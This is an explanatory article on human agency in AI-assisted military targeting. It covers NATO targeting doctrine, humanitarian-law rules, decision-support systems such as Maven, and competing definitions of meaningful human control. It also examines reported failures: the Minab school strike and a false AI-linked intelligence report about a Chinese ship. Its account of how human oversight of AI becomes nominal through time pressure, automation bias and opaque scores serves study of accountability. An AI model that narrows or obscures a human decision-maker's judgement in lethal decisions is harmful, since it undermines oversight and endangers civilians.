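# Human agency in AI-assisted decisions to use force

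## How decisions to use force are made and where AI enters

Human agency in decisions to use force assisted by artificial intelligence (AI) is the decision-makers' capacity to understand the situation and the system they are using, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act to affect what happens, while answering for it. Armed forces now use AI to find targets, rank them and propose attacks, and a person usually still gives the approval. International debate about military AI long concentrated on weapons that attack on their own. It widened after reports that Israel in Gaza, and the forces fighting in Ukraine, were using AI to inform human decisions, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The value of a person's approval in such cases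 depends on the many steps that precede it in a modern armed force.

### The targeting process

The US joint doctrine *JP 3-60* (2018) defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for action. Targeting is the work of choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, requires a separate legal assessment of whether a target can lawfully be attacked. The doctrine divides targeting into six phases. Other armed forces use similar cycles, and in practice the phases overlap and forces return to earlier ones.

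To illustrate the phases, suppose an enemy force may be storing rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town.

In the first phase, before anyone has mentioned the warehouse, NATO's member governments act through the North Atlantic Council to approve the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when and how troops may use force) and the broad sets of targets that commanders may pursue, such as the enemy's ammunition supply. The commander of the joint task force, who runs the whole operation, sets objectives and targeting guidance within those limits.

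In the second phase, target development, intelligence analysts do most of the work. They determine how the enemy's supply system functions, where the warehouse is, what it does, how much it matters and where it is vulnerable. Intelligence staff check that the material is accurate, and legal advisers consult with the targeting staff on whether an attack would be lawful. A target validation board then decides whether the warehouse fits the commander's objectives and the law, and whether the sources are credible. The commander chairs this board or delegates that role to a staff branch. A warehouse that passes goes onto a list of valid targets, sometimes with restrictions on when or how to attack it, while a hospital would go onto the no-strike list.

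In the third phase, staff specialists work out which weapons or other means could produce the effect the commander wants, estimate the harm to nearby civilians, and recommend a combination of actions. Under the doctrine, these means can also include cyber operations and attempts to influence behaviour.

The fourth phase is called "commander's decision". The commander ranks the nominated targets and gives final approval to the list, which serves as a formal order to the air, land and naval commands below. Staff brief the commander on particular weapons only if required, mainly when the staff cannot remove the risk of collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property). The commander can then approve or cancel the engagement.

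In the fifth phase, the subordinate commands turn the list into missions, and pilots, gunners and other operators carry them out. Approving an engagement requires what NATO calls target engagement authority, which a commander may delegate depending on the type of target, the risk and the expected collateral damage. The attacking force also needs positive identification, a reasonable certainty that the thing at this location is a valid military objective. The facts can change up to the last moment. If the rockets leave the warehouse or civilians enter it, the people in charge may have to suspend or cancel the attack.

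In the sixth phase, analysts assess the damage, including harm to civilians, and staff recommend either attacking the warehouse again or removing it from the list.

A deliberate attack can take weeks or months to prepare. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period, and staff must complete any missing target development and validation in the time they have. In both cases, legal advisers advise commanders, who remain responsible. NATO also asks for formal records of the decision-making and advice, especially in the second and fourth phases.

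The commander at the top of the targeting process has always depended on other people's selections. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate by the scholar Merel Ekelhof that intelligence personnel perform roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. Anyone arguing that AI takes decisions away from commanders has to account for how many of those decisions commanders never made themselves.

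### Three legal rules

The attack on the warehouse must comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most here.

Distinction is the rule that an attacker may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. A warehouse that holds the enemy's rockets can be a military objective, but if it holds only grain for the town, it is a civilian object and attacking it is unlawful. Many buildings have both military and civilian uses, and NATO leaves it to commanders and other decision-makers to classify them in good faith, using the information available at the time.

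Even an attack on a lawful target must be proportionate. The civilian losses the attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates. Suppose the warehouse holds a dozen obsolete rockets and shares a wall with a block of flats where families live. Destroying it could well be unlawful, even though the rockets are a lawful target. No formula converts military advantage into civilian lives, so somebody has to weigh one against the other before the attack, based on what is foreseeable.

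The third rule, precautions in attack, requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, where "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances with the information reasonably available. If day labourers leave the warehouse at six, the commander may have to schedule the strike for that night or choose a smaller munition. An attacker who can gain a similar advantage from several objectives must also choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

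All three rules require a judgement based on the facts at a particular place and time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must make these judgements and answer for them. It commissioned the researcher Arthur Holland Michel to write the report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024). In its observations on the report, the ICRC accepts that commanders may use computer analyses to inform themselves, as they commonly do already, but doubts that a commander who relies on one system's output alone would meet the duty to assess the available information.

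### What a decision-support system does

A decision-support system is software that analyses, predicts or recommends to inform a human decision. Navigation software, for example, shows roads and traffic and proposes a route, but the driver still controls the car. Militaries have used such systems for decades. Many follow fixed rules. A tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, for instance, always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems use machine learning, in which the software builds its own model from examples. Such a system labels an object a missile because the object resembles things labelled "missile" in its training data. It can handle problems that nobody could write out as rules, but users find its outputs harder to predict and explain.

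Nadibaidze and colleagues sort these systems by what they do. Descriptive systems collect and organise data about what is there, so an analyst looking at the warehouse sees a map with the trucks in the yard already counted and labelled. Predictive systems might use the traffic in and out to estimate how likely it is that the building holds rockets, or that the enemy will move them within two days. Prescriptive systems recommend a course of action, such as striking tonight with a certain aircraft and a certain bomb. One system can do all three. The ICRC gives the example of a single output that puts 85 per cent confidence on a vehicle being an enemy battle tank and identifies long-range artillery as the best response.

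The types need different kinds of checking. An analyst can compare a label with the image, but can't check a prediction about people that way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes sharply between predictions about people and predictions based on physical laws. Software can compute where a shell will land, but there are no accurate models of what an enemy will do next and little directly observed data, and some uncertainty will remain however good the software becomes. A recommendation may rest on both kinds of prediction without showing the user which is which.

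### How it differs from an autonomous weapon system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. People still decide, in advance and in general terms, which types of target it may attack, in what area and for how long. The weapon then applies those decisions to whatever its sensors detect. With a decision-support system, a person decides whether to attack a specific target, such as a warehouse.

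Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the execution phase, while decision-support systems can contribute from target development through damage assessment. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms no one until a person believes the output and acts on it.

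Some equipment can fall on either side of this division, depending on its setting. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target without the operator.

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, the legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that systems which supposedly only assist now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can thereby constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They dispute the impression that decision support is harmless because a person stands between a software error and a strike. Whether they are right depends on what that person is able to do, which a working system can illustrate.

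### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the main AI-enabled targeting software of the US armed forces, which have used it in the war against Iran. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone video. Google took part at first but withdrew after its employees protested. The software company Palantir is now the main contractor.

Users of the Maven Smart System see a map that combines feeds from satellites, drones, radar and other sources. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Computer-vision models pick out objects in the imagery, and the display puts yellow boxes around potential targets and blue ones around no-strike zones. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user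 selects a detected target and compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or other asset that could strike it. An algorithm can propose and rank those assets. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same system. Maven therefore both describes the situation and recommends actions. Its developers have also added language models, which can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action.

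AI appeals to armed forces first because of the volume of data they collect. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded so much video that analysts never watched some of it. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts spent about 3 per cent of their time on analysis and the rest on gathering the data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that moving from a detection to a strike meant transferring information by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

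Speed is the other attraction. The ICRC report cites an experiment from the early 2000s in which a planning tool cut one planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. The ICRC also takes seriously the humanitarian argument that faster and wider analysis could show a commander the families next door to the warehouse when a tired staff officer would have missed them.

The best-known figures on Maven concern staffing. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises. Using Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the US cell that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. This comparison cannot establish CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up targeting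 decisions without any loss of rigour or quality of judgement. It compares exercises with a war, and it measures how few people can keep up a given pace rather than how well they judge each target.

Probasco reports that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per target.

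### What the person decides

On such a screen, the warehouse would appear in a yellow box beside a ranked list of aircraft that could reach it. By the time an officer checks and approves the plan, the software has already picked this building out from thousands of others, matched the trucks in its yard to a pattern, and put one aircraft at the top of the list. In the 2003 cell, people did much of this work, and an officer with doubts could ask them about it. In the ICRC report, Holland Michel worries that a complex system can combine so many of these steps into a single output that the human can only accept or refuse a finished plan.

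The officer who approved the attack may have weighed the value of hitting the rockets against the danger to the families next door, or may only have judged that the software is generally reliable. The record of the approval could look the same in both cases, so it might not show what the officer decided.

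## What human agency means, and how it differs from control and presence

Whether an officer's approval is a real decision depends on what the officer was able to do beforehand and whether he or she did it. Researchers have tried to define human agency in terms of that ability.

### The definitions

The most detailed definition comes from *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the AutoPractices Project at the University of Southern Denmark for people who regulate, build and use military AI. It defines human agency as the capacity of a person working with an AI system to "understand and reasonably foresee a system's functions and effects in a relevant context", to "deliberate and decide upon suitable actions in a timely manner", and to "act in a way that can impact the use of the system".

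Human agency requires understanding both the situation and the software. An analyst may know a town well, and know that the software is good at recognising trucks in satellite images, but not know how it will perform on images of that town under snow. Deliberation has to finish while the decision is still open, and the action that follows has to affect what happens.

These demands can compete. At its workshops, the AutoPractices team presented a scenario in which underwater drones help naval operators judge possible targets. In one design, software on the drones selects which data to send and what to put first on the operators' screens, which limits the operators' understanding because they never see what the software left out. In the other, the drones send everything, but limited bandwidth delays the data and leaves the operators less time.

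The team took its definition from a review of earlier research and included it in the questionnaire it sent to outside experts. Because the experts were given the definition's three parts to start from, their support for the finished toolkit is weak evidence that those parts are the right ones.

Ingvild Bode, who led the project, has also defined agency more briefly. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) calls it the ability to make choices and act. Bode adds that society and culture shape this ability and that choosing involves the capacity to reason. In notes for an international meeting in Geneva, *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, Bode (2026) calls it "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes".

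The 2025 version includes choice and reason but doesn't require the choice to have any effect. The 2026 version requires an effect but leaves out deliberation. Neither mentions time or understanding of the machine. An officer who wants a warehouse destroyed might approve the strike two seconds after it appears on the screen. The officer intended the outcome and brought it about, so this looks like agency under the 2026 wording, but not under the AutoPractices definition unless two seconds were enough to deliberate.

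The short version is better in one respect, because it refers to affecting outcomes, while the toolkit refers only to affecting the use of the system. For decisions about force, the effect on the attack is what matters. An officer who switches off the software affects its use, but if another headquarters then uses the same list to strike the warehouse, the families next door are no safer.

The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Agency*, a general glossary entry with no military purpose, describes agency as turning "autonomous choices into action with real effect". The word "autonomous" requires the choice to be the person's own. None of the three parts in the toolkit mentions this requirement or the options the person has to choose from, so a decision-maker could satisfy all three while looking at a single proposal.

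*Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, a global commission on military AI that the Dutch government launched, names the preservation of "human moral agency" as a core issue, alongside human oversight and the attribution of responsibility. The commissioners distinguish legal from moral responsibility, and each kind applies both before and after an act. Before the attack, the officer has duties, such as finding out who lives beside the warehouse. Afterwards, other people may blame or praise the officer, demand compensation or ask for an explanation. The commissioners reject the idea that people can transfer accountability for such judgements to an AI system.

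The toolkit's definition does not require people to answer for what they do. A contractor whose name nobody records could understand the system, deliberate and stop the strike without ever having to explain that decision. One could say that this contractor has agency but escapes accountability, or that agency in the full moral sense includes answering for what one does. The choice of label matters less than the fact that accountability depends on these abilities, since it would be unfair to make people answer for an attack that they had no means of understanding, weighing or stopping.

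### Taking the parts away one at a time

The easiest way to tell whether a decision-maker needs all three capacities is to look at cases where one is missing. Suppose three officers, on different days, each receive a recommendation to strike the warehouse.

Captain Hale has an hour to review a strike on a warehouse and can stop it with a word. The screen gives the warehouse a score of 92, which she takes to mean a 92 per cent chance that there are rockets inside. The score actually measures how closely the traffic there resembles traffic at rocket depots the army found last winter. It is now harvest time, and trucks come and go at grain stores at the same hours, so a grain store could also score highly. Nobody has told her any of this. She carefully weighs the threat from the rockets against the danger to the families next door, and approves the strike. Her deliberation is sound, but it relies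 on a mistaken belief about what the score means.

Captain Ortiz helped to test the software and knows about the harvest problem. He too can stop the strike. He knows exactly what to check in the images of the yard, but he needs four minutes to go through them, and the recommendation reaches him 20 seconds before the aircraft has to release its bomb. He can refuse any recommendation he has no time to examine, and perhaps he should. But that is a decision about how to treat late recommendations in general. It would be the same whether the building held rockets or grain, so he has no chance to decide about this warehouse in particular.

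Captain Lund has the knowledge and two hours to use it. She goes through the images, concludes that the trucks carry grain, and presses "reject". But headquarters locked the strike list at noon, so the button now only adds a note to the file, and the aircraft bombs the warehouse. Lund understood the situation and judged it correctly, but her decision had no effect on the strike.

Each officer lacks one capacity, and that alone stops the officer from deciding the attack. All three capacities therefore look necessary, but they are not quite sufficient. Captain Reed has Hale's hour, Ortiz's knowledge and the power to call off the strike, yet he approves it without opening the file. He has the capacity to decide but doesn't use it. The AutoPractices wording obscures his case because it defines the *exercise* of agency as a capacity. Ortiz can say that nobody gave him time, but Reed has no such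 excuse. The remedies also differ, because another hour would help Ortiz but not Reed.

### In, on and off the loop

Military writers often describe a person's role as in, on or off the decision-making loop. Bode and Wood (2026), writing in *Ethics and Information Technology*, use these terms in much the same way. A person in the loop has to authorise force before the system applies it, either by considering a specific target or by picking from a list. With a person on the loop, the system finds and attacks targets by itself while the person supervises and can override it. With people off the loop, nobody can guide or stop the system once it is under way.

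These terms describe a person's place in the procedure, but not what the person can do there. Hale, Ortiz and Reed were all in the loop, and on paper Lund was too.

Air defence shows how little a person's place in or on the loop can guarantee human agency. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, traces how designers have automated these systems since the 1960s because they thought people too slow to stop low-flying missiles. Operators became supervisors, who may have nothing useful to do for long stretches and then have to act on the output of a system too complex for them to follow. Whether they are in or on the loop, they often have only a couple of seconds to decide about the use of force. Bode counts such problems among the causes of failures in which air defences shot down three civilian airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and friendly forces in two incidents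 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Outsiders can't always tell even whether a person was in the loop. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a small drone that explodes on its target, to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator performs the drone's missions from start to finish, but it had earlier advertised the drone as having both autonomous and manual modes.

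Bode uses the term nominal control for situations in which people appear to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to perform them. Ortiz, who lacked time, and Hale, who lacked information, both fit this definition. An exhausted officer facing the two-hundredth target of a shift may lack cognitive capacity. The definition leaves out Lund, who had all three but no power to change the result. Her control was just as nominal, so a complete definition would also cover people who lack that power.

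*The Autonomous Conductor?*, an article from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, uses similar words to describe a subtler condition. The commander stays "nominally in charge" while decision-support tools narrow the options the commander perceives and put certain targets first. Such a commander might still have plenty of time and accurate information about everything on the screen.

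A person can also keep the post but lose the capacity to oversee the system, according to research on civilian AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers and deployers leave nearly all the work of oversight to users. Interfaces include instructions to review and double-check but give users almost no means of doing so, and long use of automated systems weakens the skills that checking requires. If that holds for targeting, an officer who could have caught the harvest error in the first month may miss it in the twelfth, with no change in the procedure. The work is a position paper and contains no test of military staff, so applying its argument to them remains an inference.

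### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons saw early on that a person could press a button and yet might control nothing important. In 2013 Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, called on the UK government to regulate these weapons and coined the phrase "meaningful human control", which he wanted people to have over individual attacks. A 2016 paper by Heather Roff and Moyes developed the idea, though Wood thinks it did not fully explore how such control relates to the other legal and ethical rules of war.

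In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven wrote that policymakers and engineers still had no detailed theory of the phrase, and supplied one. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Roughly, people have "guidance control" over an action when the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to mechanisms that include machines, and arrived at two conditions.

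The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. If families move in beside the warehouse, that is a reason against using a large bomb, and the system's output should change accordingly. The system must also respond to plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one relevant person with a proper moral understanding of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything of moral importance around them.

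Agency is different because it belongs to a particular person, whereas tracking is a property of a system. An armed force could therefore meet either standard and fail the other. If targeting software responded to every relevant reason and a senior commander understood it thoroughly, tracking and tracing could both hold even if the officer approving the strikes were Ortiz, with his 20 seconds. Conversely, an officer who knows that the software ignores the families, has time to look for them and can refuse the strike has agency, even though the software tracks very little.

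### Judgement

Governments haven't settled on a single term. According to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, the United States officially speaks of human judgement, NATO of "judgment and care", and the United Kingdom of "appropriate human oversight" as well as meaningful human control. Experts negotiating at the United Nations now use "context-appropriate human judgment and control". GC REAIM treats this as the latest version of meaningful human control, and Wood suspects that some states had found the older phrase too political.

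Judgement is the act of weighing considerations, such as the rockets against the families, and corresponds to the middle part of the AutoPractices definition. Lund's judgement was excellent, but it didn't give her agency. Asking for her opinion and then ignoring it could satisfy a rule that protects only judgement. Official texts that use the word usually cover more than judgement. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, for example, also calls for systems that trained operators can readily understand and for clear procedures to activate and deactivate system functions, so it covers understanding and effect too.

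### Why some researchers moved from control to agency

The case for the newer term, "agency", starts from Bode's observation that the debate about control was at first mainly concerned with the last stage of targeting, when someone releases a weapon. By then, other people have chosen the training data, set the thresholds and designed the screen. Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* that attention to this last stage cannot secure agency by itself, and that agency has to be built in from before development until the review after use. Hale's mistake illustrates this, because the people who could most easily have prevented it were those who labelled the score and those who trained her.

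Bode's other reason is that "control" suggests influence in one direction, from the person to the tool. A targeting screen also influences the person. It draws attention to some buildings and away from others, and it takes over part of the perceiving and sorting that officers used to do themselves. Bode goes further and describes agency as distributed, meaning that the capacity to act arises from the interaction between person and tool and is not held by the human alone. One can accept that the influence runs both ways without accepting this view of agency.

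One objection to agency is that it is a vaguer term than control and harder to test. Bode grants that it is a philosophical concept with many different interpretations. The AutoPractices definition is more precise, but it depends on "reasonably", "suitable" and "timely", and sets no threshold for any of them. US Army leaders who hope for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour could call 72 seconds per target timely, and the definition would not rule this out. Presence seems easy to verify, because an inspector can check whether the software can launch an attack without someone pressing a key.

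This complaint is reasonable, especially against the one-line definitions, but "control" had the same weakness. Bode found that states broadly agree on the need for human control but leave unclear how much is enough, while their use of air-defence systems has set a low standard in practice. And parts of agency can be tested. An armed force could plant errors in a set of recommendations and count how many its officers catch in the time they would have in war, or it could press "reject" during an exercise and see whether the strike stops. The three-part definition at least identifies what to test, but somebody will have to set the pass mark for each kind of decision.

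### Weapons that extend the user's will

Wood argues that someone who launches a weapon and cannot call it back may still control it fully, and that approving every strike may not give a person any control. This challenges the assumption, common among people who care about human agency, that agency shrinks as the human moves from in the loop to off the loop.

Nobody can redirect a long-range artillery shell once it is fired or supervise an anti-tank mine once it is laid, but few people think this puts these weapons outside human control. On this argument, control depends on whether the user understands the weapon well enough to foresee and limit what it will do. The user of an autonomous weapon can limit it in many ways, such as choosing one with a range of five miles, programming it to switch off after an hour, loading a list of markings it must not attack, or requiring matching readings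 from several sensors before it fires.

Wood's main example is a weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent user keeps it away from farms and building sites, or uses it at night when enemy tanks are deployed and farmers are asleep. If the user wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square and the weapon does so, it has carried out the user's will. Wood calls such a system "will-extending" and argues that it makes no decisions of its own, because machines only execute processes. Even if it hits a bulldozer, the user who accepted that risk was still in control, just as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade without controlling every fragment.

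This also leads Wood to reject the tracking condition. Suppose you set your office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and a colleague whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous comes to visit. The thermostat cannot respond to this moral reason for a warmer room. Yet it is plainly under your control, and if the colleague suffers, you are at fault for forgetting. Wood thinks careless use of a weapon is likewise a misuse of control and not a loss of it. A defender of tracking could answer that the relevant system includes the person who sets the thermostat, and that this larger system failed to respond to the colleague's illness.

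Wood continues that if control had to be direct and cover each attack, it would rule out missile defences that many armed forces already use and few people object to. The demand would then amount to an undeclared ban. Some on the other side have since moved closer to this position. Roff wrote in 2024 that meaningful human control had never meant direct physical control of weapons, but concerned the processes and rules by which humans govern them.

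Wood is more critical of decision-support systems. The person sees the recommendation before starting to think, and then thinks within a frame that the software has set. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants, then encourages the person to defer. Wood argues that people who simply defer have stopped acting as agents and have become "meat-robots pressing buttons", even though they formally make every choice to strike. Wood calls systems that people use in this way "will-offloading", but accepts that better design and training can prevent such deference.

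The first half of the argument fits the three-part definition better than one might expect. The user can understand the anti-tank weapon, deliberate for days and decide whether and how to launch it, so all three capacities apply to the launch. After launch, the user can no longer respond to anything new. If a flood sends the farmers out on their bulldozers at midnight, nobody can call the weapon off, although the law may require an attacker to cancel the attack when the facts change. With a grenade, such changes have only a few seconds to occur, while a weapon that searches for an hour leaves far more time for them. Wood accepts that precautions must grow with the distance in time and space between release and impact. At some distance they will not be enough, because the user can no longer reasonably foresee what the weapon will encounter.

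Wood's contrast between autonomous weapons and decision support is less convincing, because it compares a careful user of autonomous weapons with a careless reader of recommendations. A commander might just as easily launch an autonomous weapon on its default settings, and an analyst might write down what would count as evidence of rockets before looking at the software's score. Human agency depends on how people use the system and what their organisation gives them time to do. It also depends on whose will is meant. A general who sets the criteria for a targeting system may see them faithfully applied in 500 strikes, even though the captains who approve those strikes decide nothing for themselves.

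## Understanding the context of an attack

Understanding is the first part of human agency. A person who approves an attack has to understand the situation: who and what is at the target, what has changed there since anyone last looked, and what the attack is for. They also have to understand the software system behind the recommendation: which data it used, what it leaves out, and how it tends to go wrong.

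People can easily forget the purpose of an attack. Suppose a warehouse at the edge of a town contains rockets, but yesterday another unit destroyed every launcher that could have fired them. Destroying the rockets now gains much less, while the danger to the families next door is unchanged, so an attack that was proportionate two days ago may now be excessive. An officer whose screen shows the building and its probable contents, but nothing about launchers, has no way to notice this change.

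The treaty rules on precautions address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that few other provisions of international humanitarian law so plainly imply a human being. Lawyers tend to assume that this person is rational, unbiased and aware enough of what the technology is doing to stay in control of it. Greipl thinks this assumption is too optimistic, because AI systems influence their users' trust and attention, often without their noticing.

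### Out-of-date records and the school in Minab

A targeting database records what someone believed about a place when the entry was last updated. If the place changes and nobody corrects the entry, the people and software that rely on it will use outdated information as if it were current.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Other reports give totals as high as 175.

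The US government has said little officially. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that an investigation began in March. Lawmakers demanded its findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them as of 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). Public knowledge of the causes therefore comes from journalists, who rely heavily on unnamed officials.

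In their account, the United States had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the US military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

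US doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process.

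The dates don't quite fit the common journalistic description of Minab as a case of old imagery. The New York Times reported that the pictures used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, but the coloured walls and the football pitch were visible the year before. Either the targeting staff had pictures that lacked these details, or nobody recognised the details as signs of a school. Newer images would have helped if the details were missing, but if they were present, somebody needed to examine the existing images properly.

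The role of AI is less certain than Erfan's headline suggests. The Bloomberg investigation that Erfan summarises lists overreliance on AI as one cause among several, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. The US military did use Maven in the campaign, with Anthropic's language model Claude built into it, and The Decoder cites earlier reports that the combination suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts leave open whether the software proposed the school, or whether people took it from an existing list and Maven only displayed or ranked it. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported not knowing what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web (June 2026), in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*

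US officials said some Central Command staff had counted on the Maven software to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets, 凤凰网 reported. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Palantir has since changed the software to re-examine the intelligence before making a recommendation, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026).

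If the officials are right, both kinds of understanding failed at Minab. The targeting staff misunderstood the situation when they took a school for a military facility. Some of them also misunderstood the system, believing that the software was looking for such mistakes, which gave them less reason to look themselves. The first mistake could have happened without AI. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some US target data was 10 or 20 years old, and staff relying on data that old can strike the wrong building even if their only software is a database.

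Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson from the case and want more automation. Software that compared every target with a public service such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review, which might well have saved the school. Someone would still need the time and training to follow up the warning. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career for two decades. He could barely find people for these jobs in 2017. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

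### Scores, merged reports and fluent text

Even with current data, an officer can misjudge a target by misreading the system's output, such as a confidence score. Suppose software examines 1,000 warehouses, of which 20 hold rockets. It correctly flags 18 of those 20 (90 per cent) and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 (5 per cent). A flagged warehouse therefore has only about a 27 per cent chance of holding rockets (18 out of 67), although the software classified about 95 per cent of all the warehouses correctly.

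To judge from the alarm whether the building holds rockets, the officer needs to know how often the software errs, which is knowledge of the system, and roughly how common rocket stores are in that district, which is knowledge of the situation. If half the warehouses there held rockets, the same alarm would be right about 95 per cent of the time. The officer should therefore treat alarms from the same software very differently depending on how common rocket stores are in the district.

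A score also comes without reasons. In the Lieber Institute article, Greipl gives the example of software that tracks how people walk and behave to pick out possible threats. Its developers have to make assumptions about how civilians move, so the software may flag a civilian who has an unusual gait, uses an assistive device or behaves in ways missing from the training data. An officer who saw that the person's gait had raised the score could discount it, but an officer who sees only the number can only trust it or not. Greipl adds that decision-makers are likely to miss such errors when the output matches what they already assumed.

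Another problem with treating the number as an answer to a legal question is that it only estimates how much a person resembles the threats in the software's data. The legal question depends on the person's actual status and conduct, and on the rules for how an attacker should act when in doubt. A high resemblance may be good evidence, but somebody still has to decide whether it is enough, and Greipl warns that users may overlook the difference between the two ways of reasoning.

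Data fusion, the merging of information from many sources into one picture, creates a different difficulty because its value depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose an informant says there are rockets in a warehouse. An analyst sends a drone to look and, because of the tip, labels the trucks in the yard "possible rocket transport". A third report then cites the drone images. An officer who reads all three can see that they go back to one informant. If the software merges them into a single entry marked "three sources", the individual facts may be accurate, but the officer sees what looks like strong confirmation because the entry doesn't show how the reports are linked.

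Language models make this worse because they can write equally smooth paragraphs from good and bad evidence. An analyst who writes "possibly" has usually chosen the word to reflect the evidence, but a hedge in a model's text may only reflect how such reports are usually worded. Readers who have learned to judge a report partly by its wording lose a useful signal.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship. The report was false, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the CNN article that revealed the episode on 18 September.

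This story rests on narrower evidence than the one about Minab. CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and Central Command did not immediately comment to the news agency AFP, whose account appears in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Two of the sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Only one source said that the report "almost started a war".

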